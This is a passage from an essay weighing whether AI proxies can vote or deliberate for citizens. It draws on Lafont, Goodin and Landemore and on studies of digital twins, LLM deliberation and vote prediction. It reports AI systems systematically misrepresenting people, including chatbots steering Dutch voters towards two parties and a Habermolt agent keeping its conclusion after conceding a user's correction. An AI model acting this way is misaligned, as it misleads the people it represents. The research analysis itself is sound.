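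The vote on the pipes has the same feature. A citizen might support the charge because no child should drink lead, whatever it costs to prevent. Then she should probably also support removing lead paint from old schools. Or she might support it because replacing the pipes now is cheaper than replacing them later, which commits her to nothing about paint. If her proxy votes yes and she reads only the result, she doesn't know which view she is supposed to hold. Even if the proxy wrote down a reason, she would still have to work out whether it was consistent with her other views.

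Citizens don't reflect on most of the laws their elected representatives pass, but Lafont still accepts elected representation. She requires that citizens be able to endorse the laws on reflection, not that they have already reflected on each one. A citizen with an AI proxy keeps that ability, because she can read a bill after her proxy has voted on it, decide what she thinks, and object if she disagrees.

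The problem is more serious when nearly everyone uses a proxy. Suppose the charge passes with 58 percent of the vote, almost all of it cast by proxies, and a pensioner on the losing side wants to reopen the question. If people had voted for themselves, she could look for yes voters and try to change their minds. With proxies, most of the people counted as yes voters have never thought about the charge. She could try to persuade their proxies instead, but a proxy that changes its vote in response still represents its principal only if the same arguments would have persuaded the principal. If the proxy waits for the principal to change her mind, the pensioner has to reach someone who got a proxy partly to avoid thinking about such things.

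People could also learn less from the size of the majority. Lafont imagines an assembly's recommendation getting 80 percent of the vote instead of 65 because people with no opinion followed it. People campaigning against it would then face what looked like overwhelming public support. Proxy votes could mislead campaigners in the same way. Election officials could reduce the problem by publishing proxy votes separately from the votes people cast themselves.

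### Whether there is a view to predict

Both the test for blind deference and the claim that a proxy passes it assume that there is a fact about what the citizen would decide. In a long dispute in democratic theory, one side holds that people come to politics with preferences, which a democratic procedure should collect and combine fairly. On this view, a proxy that accurately reads and reports the citizen's preferences has done nothing wrong. The other side holds that people form many of their political preferences by arguing, listening and having to defend what they say. If so, the citizen may have no view on the water charge for the proxy to find.

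Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object to using LLMs as voters' representatives partly because such systems treat preferences as fixed. A model trained on someone's survey choices can predict her choices on proposals she hasn't seen, but it doesn't expose her to the arguments that might have changed her mind.

Asking people whether a prediction was right does not easily settle the dispute. Lazar and Manuali describe a project, *Generative Social Choice*, in which a model learned about people's views and wrote statements to represent them. Afterwards, 84 percent of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". The model may have found what they already thought, but someone with a half-formed opinion may also adopt a fluent version of it when she reads it, and she would give the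 same answer.

The most plausible position lies somewhere between the two. People have fairly stable values and loyalties, and work out what these imply when a question comes up. So a citizen might vote one way just after reading about lead poisoning and another way just after reading about cost overruns at the water company. If she talked to people on both sides, she might decide instead that the company should pay for half the pipes, which isn't an option on the ballot.

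So debate can change the options as well as people's choices between them. Proxies can do some of this, since Habermolt's agents draft new statements. A group of proxies might well propose splitting the bill, and the citizens could then say whether they liked the idea.

If people form views in this way, Lafont's test becomes less definite, because "what she would have decided" could have several answers. This doesn't help the case for the proxy, because without a single answer, the proxy is partly choosing the citizen's opinion for her.

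In another reply to critics, *A militant defence of democracy*, Lafont (2020) argues that political decisions should respond to considered public opinion, not simply to whatever people happen to think. To form a considered opinion, she writes, a person has to notice the issue, get some evidence about it, and find out what the alternatives are and what is at stake. The citizen with the lead pipes has done none of this. Her proxy has done something like all of it, which might make its vote more considered than any opinion of hers, but it hasn't given her a considered opinion.

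### Deliberating alone and with others

In *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2000), Goodin pointed out that the citizens of a whole country can't all talk to one another. He suggested that they do much of their deliberating in their own heads, by imagining themselves in other people's positions and weighing what those people would say. Novels and films can help with this by showing people lives unlike their own.

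It is useful to treat this personal deliberation separately from the collective kind, because different uses of AI remove different parts of each.

| What the AI does | Personal deliberation | Collective deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy votes on the citizen's profile while she sleeps | None on this bill | None that involves her |
| Proxies debate, and citizens read a summary before they vote | Some | She hears other people's likely arguments but can't answer them |
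| An adviser puts the case for and against to her, and she votes | Yes | Only if she also talks to other people |
| A mediator passes written opinions and criticisms between citizens | Yes | Yes, though in writing and through software |

A proxy that acts on its own therefore removes both kinds of deliberation. The interview may prompt some personal deliberation, since a person who has to explain why she opposes taxes might notice that she doesn't oppose all of them, but it takes place before there is a bill to deliberate about.

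AI seems better suited to supporting the deliberation Goodin described than to replacing it. Before the citizen votes, an adviser could ask her to imagine being a pensioner with a fixed income, or the parent of a baby in an old house. She might do this better with the adviser's help than alone, because most people are poor at imagining lives they know nothing about. It would also take her a few minutes instead of an evening at a town hall.

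Imagined opponents raise only the objections that someone expects from them. The citizen, or her software, might expect a pensioner to complain about the cost. The real pensioner might say that she would gladly pay, but that the company charged for new pipes ten years ago and never installed them. Lafont's requirement is therefore harder to meet than Goodin's, because under it people owe justifications to their actual fellow citizens, whose objections they can't always guess.

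### Keeping language models away from the vote

Lazar and Manuali looked at systems that researchers had built to support democracy, mainly in the year or so after OpenAI released GPT-4. The LLMs in these systems summarized what people said, combined many opinions into a few statements, facilitated discussions, or represented individuals by predicting what they would choose. The last role differs from the others because the model supplies the individual's own contribution to the decision.

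Lazar and Manuali conclude that LLMs should stay "well clear" of formal democratic decision-making, for two reasons. First, some parts of the democratic process are valuable for their own sake, and people shouldn't automate them. Second, people who disagree deeply and have unequal power and resources need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their interests and values, and LLMs shouldn't replace those procedures.

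The argument about procedures is strongest against a system that reads everyone's opinions and announces a result. Personal proxies cast votes that anyone can still count, so the case against them depends more on the claim that people shouldn't automate their own part in the process. Anyone making that claim has to explain why voting or forming an opinion matters apart from the result. One reason, drawn from the static-preferences objection, is that people who never take part miss any change in their preferences that taking part might have produced.

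Lazar and Manuali would instead allow AI in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups around shared concerns and hold their leaders to account. The citizen would still cast her own vote, but she could learn from an LLM that the bill exists and what it would do about lead. The LLM could also help her find neighbours with the same pipes, or help them write to their legislator.

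This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it doesn't remove the problem of who controls the models. Opinions form in the informal public sphere, so a provider with an interest in water prices could influence the vote as much by slanting its model's descriptions of the bill as by adjusting proxies. But a citizen who has read a slanted summary can still talk to someone who read a different one before she votes. Her neighbours would have less chance to correct a slanted proxy, because they might not know how it was going to vote.

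### What happens when language models deliberate

Perhaps proxies could reason together on the citizens' behalf. That would require groups of LLMs to do what groups of people do when they deliberate well. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner 2026) tests whether they do, drawing mainly on Flechtner's benchmark study of discussions among five AI agents. The study covered 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed and used 11 model configurations from five families, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some groups received a bare request to deliberate, and some received detailed instructions about respect, reasons and the common good. Others only answered the study's survey twice, without discussion, to show how much answers changed by chance. Five repetitions of each combination made 1,980 runs.

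The outcome measure is the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which political scientists developed for human assemblies. Before and after the discussion, each participant rates a list of considerations, such as "limit the influence of private insurers", and ranks a few policies. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely their ratings of the considerations correlate (*c*) and how closely their rankings of the policies correlate (*p*). The index for the group is

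DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |*c* − *p*|.

Suppose two citizens have similar views on the considerations, with a correlation of 0.8, but rank the policies differently, with a correlation of 0.3. The gap is 0.5, so their score is 0. They talk, and one realizes that a discount for poor households would meet his main objection to the charge. If their rankings now correlate at 0.7, the gap is 0.1 and their score rises to 0.8. Two people who disagree equally about considerations and policies, say at −0.6 on both, get the maximum score of 1. People therefore score well when their policy preferences fit their reasons in a way they share, even if they disagree.

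The AI groups sounded as though they were deliberating well, averaging 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of how respectful, reasoned and engaged a discussion is, compared with 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. But their DRI rose by only about 0.029 under the detailed instructions, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies, and the simpler instructions had no reliable effect. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The effect was negative on Swiss healthcare reform and on a policy on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner concludes that the models do worst on contested questions of value, where deliberation is most needed. He also warns that the results for single topics are only suggestive, because the study covered just 12 topics.

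The agents also disagreed much less at the start. On a measure of how far apart participants' survey answers were, human groups started at about 18.8 and AI groups at about 6.5. Mixing models from different companies raised the AI figure only to about 9.5. People moved somewhat closer together during discussion, while the agents drifted very slightly apart. Flechtner treats this as a reversal of the human pattern, though groups that nearly agree at the start have little room to converge. The lack of initial disagreement matters more than the drift. In the transcripts, agents politely added to one another's points and rarely defended incompatible positions.

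Proxies built from interviews would presumably differ more, because the people they represent do. A small pilot of 60 discussions came closer to testing this. Flechtner grouped the survey answers of real assembly members into five clusters per topic, had a model describe each viewpoint, and gave each agent one description. Diversity rose to about 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI didn't improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but no more about the policies, whereas in the human assemblies agreement about policies rose the most.

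Two features of the pilot make this result difficult to interpret. On one topic the five clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, but each cluster's viewpoint got one agent, so one person's unusual opinions counted as much as those of fourteen people. The instructions also told each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently", so it isn't very surprising that the agents kept their policy preferences.

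But a proxy would need a similar instruction, or it might abandon the views of the person it represents as soon as another proxy made a good argument. Flechtner cites research in which agents with assigned personas became more alike as they debated. A proxy that keeps to the person's views is therefore much like the ambassadors Burke didn't want in Parliament. A proxy that deliberates freely may come to a better conclusion, but it needs a way to tell whether the argument that persuaded it would also have persuaded that person.

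The study tested ordinary models without training them to deliberate or giving them interviews with particular people to draw on. Companies have since released more capable models, which may do better. The study shows that a courteous, well-argued transcript is poor evidence that proxies have deliberated, but it doesn't prove that they can't. Flechtner would use LLMs as tools to help people deliberate, by translating, organizing meetings, summarizing information, moderating rule violations or suggesting considerations people have overlooked. He wouldn't count their contributions as independent reasoning in the group.

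### Only a few people ever deliberate

Defenders of proxies can reply that proxies would replace a kind of reasoning together that has never existed on a large scale. If each of a million citizens spoke for one minute, the speeches would take 694 days without a break. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that even the Athenian Assembly was a form of representation, because the citizens who turned up decided for the larger number who did not. She prefers open assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. If a few hundred strangers can deliberate for everyone, it seems odd to object to a million citizens each sending a proxy.

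Lafont has a good answer to the point about numbers. She thinks of deliberation as something that goes on for years in newspapers, courts, campaigns, families and workplaces, with different people joining in at different times, rather than as one enormous conversation. Newspapers improve public deliberation even though few people write for them. An assembly can do the same if it gives the public its reasons and leaves people to judge them. She objects only when the assembly's decision takes effect before the public has deliberated on it.

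A debate between proxies could serve the same purpose as an advisory assembly. Proxies could argue about the water charge for a week, and a newspaper could publish the strongest arguments on each side, along with the proposal to make the company pay half. Citizens would then have more to reason about than they do now. The problem arises when the proxies' votes become law before anyone has read their arguments.

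Landemore's case for including many people gives a further reason for caution about proxies. According to Flechtner, she holds that deliberation produces good decisions because it draws on different perspectives. A few hundred people chosen by lot differ in their jobs, families and mistakes. A million proxies would each have a profile, but if most of them ran on two or three models, they would tend to fill the gaps in those profiles in similar ways.

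### Power as well as reasons

Another reply is that politics was never mainly an exchange of reasons. Parties, unions, donors and threats decide many political outcomes, and the side with the better argument often loses. If so, a citizen whose proxy bargains effectively might have more say over her laws than one who reasons carefully with her neighbours and is ignored.

Paul Sörensen raised a related objection to Lafont, worrying that deliberative democrats value argument above other forms of political action. She replied that slogans, demonstrations and sit-ins are better than arguments at getting the public to notice an issue. She thinks no argument could have convinced white Americans about police brutality as the video of George Floyd's killing did. She judges any such action by whether it supports laws that could withstand public scrutiny. She also thinks people almost always have to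 fight for their rights.

This makes her view more realistic, but it also makes proxies look like worse substitutes for citizens. The families with lead pipes may be a small minority who will lose any vote, however well their proxies argue. They could still carry bottles of their tap water to the capitol, refuse to pay their bills, or run a candidate against the chair of the water committee. A proxy can't do most of these things, though it could find the other families and help them arrange a meeting. People who have worked together can also do so again when the next issue comes up, while people whose proxies reached a deal overnight may not know one another.

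Proxies might have a different kind of power. If 50,000 of them agreed to vote against any legislator who opposed replacing the pipes, legislators would quickly pay attention, and the families would get their pipes, probably sooner than by marching. Whether the families had exercised that power themselves would depend on whether they had decided to make the threat or had only learned the next day that their proxies had made it for them.

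## Whether AI proxies decide as their principals would

Imagining a perfectly faithful proxy helps separate arguments about self-government, but nobody has built one. To measure how faithful real proxies are, researchers usually ask people a set of questions, hide the answers from a model, and count how many it predicts correctly. They have to choose what counts as a match. They can also score a proxy only on questions its principal has answered, so they can't check its decisions about lead pipes for a citizen who has never thought about them.

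### Same result, different votes

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a good representative by its effect on the group. Each participant has a behaviour, π, which gives the probability of everything she might say at each point in a discussion. A mechanism, τ, turns what everyone says into the next stage of the discussion and finally into an outcome, ω. The behaviour of the real group is π*, and the behaviour of the group after language models replace some or all of its members is π̃.

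One could require the models to be clones, so that π̃ equals π*. Jarrett and colleagues consider this too strict, because much of what a person says, such as her style, makes no difference to the result. Checking each remark separately can also be too lax, because small differences may build up over several rounds. They compare outcomes instead:

gap = max over τ and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(ω)] under π*, E[*Q*(ω)] under π̃ )

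*Q* lists how much each participant gains from an outcome, E is the expected value, and *L* measures the distance between the two lists. The maximum is the greatest distance over the mechanisms and payoffs. The smaller it is, the better the models represent the group.

Suppose seven citizens vote on the water charge, five for and two against. If one supporter's proxy wrongly votes no, the charge still passes by 4 to 3, so under majority rule the gap between the proxies' outcome and the citizens' is zero. Testing several voting rules can expose the mistake, since under a two-thirds rule the charge would pass with five votes and fail with four. But if one supporter's proxy votes no and one opponent's proxy votes yes, the count is still 5 to 2, and no rule that only counts votes can reveal either error. The two misrepresented citizens live under the same law either way, so they have lost nothing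 if all they wanted was the right outcome, but they have lost their votes if they wanted to cast their own.

The experiment that accompanies the definition has a similar limitation. It used records of 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five through the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. Jarrett and colleagues trained models to critique the mediator's drafts in people's place, and tested them on people and questions outside the training data. Replacing one or all of a group's critiques with the models' left the group's estimated payoffs almost unchanged.

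That estimate came from another model's predictions of how far each participant would agree with the final statement. No participant judged the substitutes. When an untrained small model replaced one person's critique, the result was only 13 percent below the ceiling on an automated comparison, against 30 percent when it replaced everyone's. Jarrett and colleagues suspect the gap arises because the mediator disregards outlying critiques. If so, a person with unusual views could have a very poor proxy with little effect on the outcome, because the mediator would have disregarded her own critique too. In one case, a participant worried that a severe tax would drive wealthy people out of the country. The small trained model wrote in his place that the draft captured the issue well.

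Jarrett and colleagues built their representatives to simulate group decisions, and say they don't advocate using them as substitutes for human accountability. For simulation, the group's decision may be all that matters, but a citizen who wants to know whether her proxy speaks for her needs a measure of its fidelity to her in particular.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The share of votes that proxies get right doesn't determine whether the group gets the right result. Suppose proxies vote on behalf of 1,000,000 people, 55 percent of whom favour a bill.

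| Proxies misread | Votes miscast | Proxies' accuracy | Recorded support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of supporters and 20 percent of opponents | 200,000 | 80 percent | 53 percent | Passes |
| 20 percent of supporters and no opponents | 110,000 | 89 percent | 44 percent | Fails |

More accurate proxies can produce the wrong result if their errors fall mostly on one side. Suppose 55% of people support a bill. If proxies misread 20% of supporters and 20% of opponents, recorded support is 53% and the bill still passes. In general, if *s* is the true share of supporters, *a* the share of supporters misread, and *b* the share of opponents misread, recorded support is *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*. When both error rates equal *e*, this becomes ½ + (1 − 2*e*)(*s* − ½), so the majority shrinks but remains a majority as long as proxies are right more often than wrong. If the errors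 fall only on supporters, misreading just over one in eleven of them is enough to defeat the bill.

Chance matters very little in a group this large. If each proxy independently had a 20 percent chance of misreading its principal, the number of yes votes would typically differ from 530,000 by about 400. Equal error rates on both sides can still change the result when a bill needs more than a simple majority. If 65 percent of voters favour a bill that needs 60 percent, and proxies misread a fifth of each side, the recorded vote will be 59 percent in favour, so the bill fails.

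It matters most, then, whether the mistakes lean one way. They often do when they share a cause, such as a model's mistaken idea of what people who dislike taxes want, but are unlikely to when they have separate causes, such as one person's rushed interview and another's sarcastic answer. Mistakes with a shared cause also affect the same people repeatedly. A careless proxy miscasts a citizen's vote occasionally, but a proxy whose model misunderstands people like her may miscast it on every bill about water.

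### What the models had to beat

In a 2024 study by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, volunteers on a Brazilian website chose between pairs of policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. The proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Although the study opens Gudiño-Rosero's 2026 dissertation, it tested models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2.

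The researchers used 8,719 choices by 267 people. They trained six models on the choices of half of the people, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from each person's age, sex, location, education and political orientation. LLaMA-2 was the most accurate, with 77 percent correct, and the next three models got 69 or 70 percent. Random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

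In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models predicted choices better than a "bundle rule", which always picks the proposal of the candidate who shares the person's political orientation. When left-wing participants chose one of Lula's proposals over one he hadn't made, the rule was right 71 percent of the time and every model at least 80 percent. The models could also predict choices between two proposals by the same candidate, which the rule can't, and got between 65 and 77 percent of them right.

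So the models' predictions reflected more than party loyalty. But the only information the models had about a person's opinions was a label such as "liberal", and they could have beaten the bundle rule partly by learning which proposals were popular with everyone. They were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for other people. Some also changed their answers when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. In some cases, the answers for the two orders matched less than 70 percent of the time.

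The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5 percent of participants explained only about 30 percent of the variation in how popular the proposals were with everyone. Adding one model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75 percent. The model got many individual choices wrong, but enough of its mistakes offset one another to improve the group estimate.

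A personal proxy would have more information about its principal than these models did. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Small and colleagues in which language models saw how people had voted on some policy statements and predicted their votes on others. The predictions were accurate and well calibrated, meaning that when a model gave a 70 percent chance of a yes, people voted yes about 70 percent of the time. A proxy needs good calibration if it is to ask its principal when it is unsure. Calibration is easier to achieve when the new statement resembles the old ones. A model could predict a principal's view on the pipes much better from twenty votes on water policy than from one remark about taxes.

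### Digital twins with hours of answers

In more recent tests, the model gets far more information about each person. According to *InterviewSim* (2026), Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that agents based on two-hour interviews reproduce people's attitudes much better than agents given only demographic facts. The interview-based agents reached a "relative accuracy" of 85 percent on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey.

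People don't always give the same answer when asked again, so researchers calculate relative accuracy by dividing the model's accuracy by the accuracy with which people's earlier answers predict their later ones. A relative accuracy of 85 percent therefore doesn't mean that 85 answers in 100 were right. Another study of digital twins reported an accuracy of 72 percent and a relative accuracy of 88 percent, which implies that people's earlier answers scored about 82 percent. That study scored answers by how close they came on the scale, so 72 percent isn't the share that matched exactly. Relative accuracy is a reasonable way to judge a model, since no proxy can be expected to predict a person better than she predicts herself. It is less reassuring to the principal, because adjusting for her inconsistency raises the proxy's score without bringing its answers closer to hers.

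Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people who had already spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Each person's digital twin, a model with all of her earlier answers in its prompt, answered the same new questions. The researchers calculated the score as 1 minus the average gap between the person's and the twin's answers, expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833.

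| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding the 500 answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved the twins' accuracy, but it did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins based on full answers might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

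The difference could change a vote. If a rating of 4 or more meant yes, the better-informed twins would get both votes right and the other pair only one. But if yes required at least 5, one of the better-informed twins would vote yes for a person who would vote no. Voting splits the scale at one point, so a small error can change the votes of people near that point but has no effect on others.

The twins did worse than average on politics. Their answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers the same model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins were more accurate for political moderates and for people with more education and income. Some of their errors were systematic. For example, they were more willing than the people they represented to pay taxes to improve health care for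 everyone. A proxy with the same bias would be inclined to vote for the pipes regardless of its principal's view.

These results probably underestimate what a political proxy could do, because most of the 500 questions concerned personality, reasoning and economic choices. An interview about politics should be more useful for predicting votes. Better models may help too, though GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro brought no overall improvement over GPT-4.1, the model used for the study's main results.

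More personal information made a bigger difference in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement. Agents given about 175 of a person's survey answers came 29 percent closer, on average, to the real distribution of answers than agents given seven demographic facts. But this only measures accuracy for the group, since the distribution would stay the same if a model swapped opinions between people.

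Both kinds of agent in that study also answered questions about financial literacy more accurately than the people they stood for, and Peng and colleagues' twins showed the same flaw. This is an error in a simulation, but a citizen might want a proxy that is better informed than she is, as Pitkin's Jones would want someone at the financial conference who understands the figures.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) simulated votes on American policy issues. Some models copied people's expressed preferences, and others gave weight to people's long-term interests. The second group came closer to expert consensus on well-understood issues. This result can't show that the people represented would have agreed with the experts, and no test of past answers can settle what they would want on reflection.

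### Mistakes that repeat

Errors are likely to cancel only if they have separate causes. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras tested this in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), using data from the American National Election Studies, which survey voters around presidential elections. They gave two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, each respondent's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and asked them to predict how that person had voted in 2012, 2016 or 2020.

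For the 5,141 respondents in 2020, Claude predicted 85 percent of votes correctly and Llama 86 percent. Claude's estimate of the Democrats' overall share was off by 3.1 points and Llama's by 1.4. But Claude underestimated the Democratic share among men in all three elections, by 8.5, 9.4 and 10.6 points, and overestimated it among women, by 3.3, 8.6 and 3.5 points. This made the gap between men and women about three times its actual size. Both models also overestimated the Republican share among voters with at most a high-school education in every election.

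A model can predict most individual votes correctly and still be far off about a group. Suppose 100 men split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and a model gets 85 of their votes right. If it misclassifies 13 Democrats as Republicans and only 2 Republicans as Democrats, it puts the Democratic share at 39 percent instead of 50. Opposite errors among women may then hide this gap in the overall total.

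Asking Claude repeatedly and taking its most common answer doesn't help, because it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99 percent of respondents. A citizen who tested her proxy this way would find it consistent even if it was wrong about her.

Attempts to correct the models' errors had mixed results. Qi and colleagues instructed the models not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community. This increased Claude's error for Native American respondents in 2020 from 12.4 points to 25.8, although the estimate is imprecise because the group had only 89 people. Removing gender from the profiles cut Claude's largest gender error by 42 percent without making its predictions significantly less accurate. But removing race moved Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters from within a point of the truth to 18.5 points too low. Whoever decides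 what goes into a profile therefore influences which groups the proxies misrepresent.

A presidential vote is easier to predict than a vote on a water charge, since a voter's ideology usually indicates their choice. But these models had only six facts about each person and no interview, so a personal proxy might avoid some of the stereotypes. Majumdar and colleagues had earlier found that, under several voting methods, AI choices matched human ones more consistently for the group than for individuals. Qi and colleagues accept that aggregation cancels out random mistakes, but their results show that it doesn't remove mistakes a model makes about a whole group.

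In *AP warns*, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), found a different shared error in chatbots that gave voting advice. Before the general election of October 2025, it compared four well-known chatbots with two established online voting advisers, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56 percent of cases, and in more than 80 percent for one chatbot. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV received 30 percent of recommendations and the alliance 25 percent.

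Some parties, including the centre-right CDA, almost never came first. According to the authority's statement in Security Management's *AP waarschuwt*, this happened even when the user's input exactly matched the party's positions. That is the most damaging result, because someone who agrees with the CDA on everything should be told to vote for it, whereas the way Kieskompas and StemWijzer score a mixture of views is open to dispute.

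The authority tested general-purpose chatbots as advisers, not proxies built from interviews, and companies have updated their models since. A voter can ignore bad advice, but a proxy with the same flaw would vote for the wrong party without asking her. Such errors would affect some groups more than others if those groups used AI more. In a survey reported in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17.2 percent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9 percent of those 55 and older.

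In these tests, the digital twins made people too similar, the simulated American voters differed too much by gender and education, and the Dutch chatbots pushed users towards two parties. These errors differ, but in each case the model seems to have relied on a familiar type of person or party when it should have used the information it had about the individual.

### Habermolt's opinions

Habermolt is one of the few places where researchers can study proxies that real people set up for themselves. Low and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the opinions that agents wrote for people in the same deliberation. Software turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Identical texts score 1.

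| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From the stored profile, without involving the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent that the user ran outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview with the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote by themselves in one deliberation began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had substantial profiles. Across the platform, agents with longer profiles wrote opinions slightly more like everyone else's, although the correlation was weak (0.15).

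Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the model's own idea of a topic instead of its information about the user. Opinions from outside agents, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another, so the problem probably isn't peculiar to one model. Interviewing users about a topic seems to recover some of the lost variety, but the evidence is weak because only 33 opinions came from these interviews. The people interviewed may also have cared more about the topic, or held more unusual views, than people whose agents joined on their own.

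The similarity of opinions doesn't establish whether they are faithful, as Low and colleagues acknowledge. If ten citizens all want the lead removed and dislike the water charge for the same reason, ten faithful opinions will be very similar. Opinions can also differ from one another while all misrepresenting their users. Suppose the platform shuffled the opinions in a deliberation so that each user got someone else's. The mean similarity would stay the same, but hardly anyone would be represented. The measure can suggest that something has gone wrong, because people's real views are unlikely to be as uniform as those opening words, but it can't identify who was misrepresented.

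### Silence from the principals

Users know whether an opinion is theirs. Only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on Habermolt had ever revised one.

The figure of 8 of 91 doesn't show whether the other 83 were satisfied. They may have read and approved every opinion, never looked, or looked and not cared enough to change anything, since Habermolt's statements bind nobody. People might pay more attention to a proxy that voted on their taxes, but they would also have many more decisions to check, and shareholders' experience with voting choices doesn't suggest much enthusiasm.

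The few corrections people made are more informative. Low and colleagues looked at 12 exchanges in which users told their agents what was wrong. About half the complaints followed an email asking people to check opinions especially likely to misrepresent them, so the exchanges aren't typical. Users often objected to how strongly the agent had stated a view. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted a second consideration mentioned alongside the first, and one couldn't understand what the agent had written for them.

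These users did not necessarily want the opposite of what the agent had said, so a yes-or-no vote might have hidden the error. On another bill, though, an agent that treats a merely supportive user as one who considers AI essential may vote for a subsidy that the user would reject. Stanford teachers writing in Free Systems about their class also found that agents had little understanding of how their principals would trade one issue off against another. The citizen's vote on the pipes depends on such a trade-off, between her dislike of taxes and her concern about lead.

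Three of the 12 exchanges in which users tried to correct their agents ended without a saved change. In one, the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, and the agent conceded the point but still concluded in favour of world government. When a correction was saved to the profile, it affected only what the agent did afterwards, so earlier opinions based on the same mistake stayed in place unless the user found and changed each one. Habermolt doesn't record whether a user is correcting the agent or has changed her mind, although only a correction is evidence that the agent misrepresented her.

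A platform could learn more by asking a principal directly than by interpreting her silence. It could pick one vote in twenty at random and ask her to decide before showing her what her proxy chose. This would measure fidelity directly, and the random sample would cover subjects on which the proxy was confident as well as those on which it asked for help. Showing her the proxy's answer first would be less reliable, because a fluent answer can persuade someone who hasn't formed an opinion. A questionnaire about trust in such proxies, like the one Anthis and colleagues used, measures confidence, which may be misplaced. The random check would take some of her attention, but at 300 measures a year she would have 15 decisions to make.

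### What accuracy would settle

Supporters of simple authorization don't need proxies to be accurate, since on their view a vote within the proxy's commission belongs to the principal even if she would have voted differently. But accuracy affects what she has agreed to. A proxy that is right 85 percent of the time gets 45 of 300 votes a year wrong, and a citizen could knowingly accept that to keep her evenings free. If the provider told her that the proxy votes as she would, she did not agree to that error rate. Accuracy would need to be reported by subject to avoid misleading her, because a proxy that predicts her votes on taxes well may predict her votes on pipes poorly.

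Even a perfect accuracy score wouldn't show that a person controls her proxy. By Pettit's standard, a provider that can change her votes at will has power over her even if it never does so. One model version's score also may not apply to its replacement. Inaccuracy matters more on this view, particularly when many proxies make the same errors. Outside auditors would have to compare people's votes with their proxies' votes, group by group, to find these shared errors.

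For people who think citizens must take part in person, a proxy's accuracy answers only the practical objections. A proxy that matched its principal's every vote would still not give her the experience of deciding, or make her the author of a law she had never considered. Defenders of proxies can argue that people don't always repeat their own earlier answers, so it is unfair to expect a proxy to match them perfectly. But a citizen who changes her mind is still giving her own answer, which a proxy isn't doing when it gets her view wrong.

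Accuracy counts for more on the view that self-government means reasoning together, because a citizen with good evidence that her proxy votes as she would isn't deferring blindly in Lafont's sense. She would need that evidence for the subject in question, and most of the tests measure what people think before they have discussed it. A proxy could score perfectly on those tests and still miss the view she would have reached after hearing from a pensioner or a parent. Errors shared by many proxies would also mislead the public about its own opinions. In the example of the million voters, supporters of the bill would think they were a 44 percent minority when they were really a 55 percent majority, and some of them would probably stop arguing for it.

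## Whether taking part matters apart from the result

Even a proxy that never misreads its principal leaves her out of the decision. Researchers have tried to find out whether people mind this by varying how much they take part in a decision and separating the effect of taking part from the effect of the result. Most of these tests measure how much people like a procedure or how fair they think it is, which doesn't show whether taking part is valuable. But several of the philosophical arguments about proxies include factual claims that such tests can check.

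### Speaking, being represented, or neither

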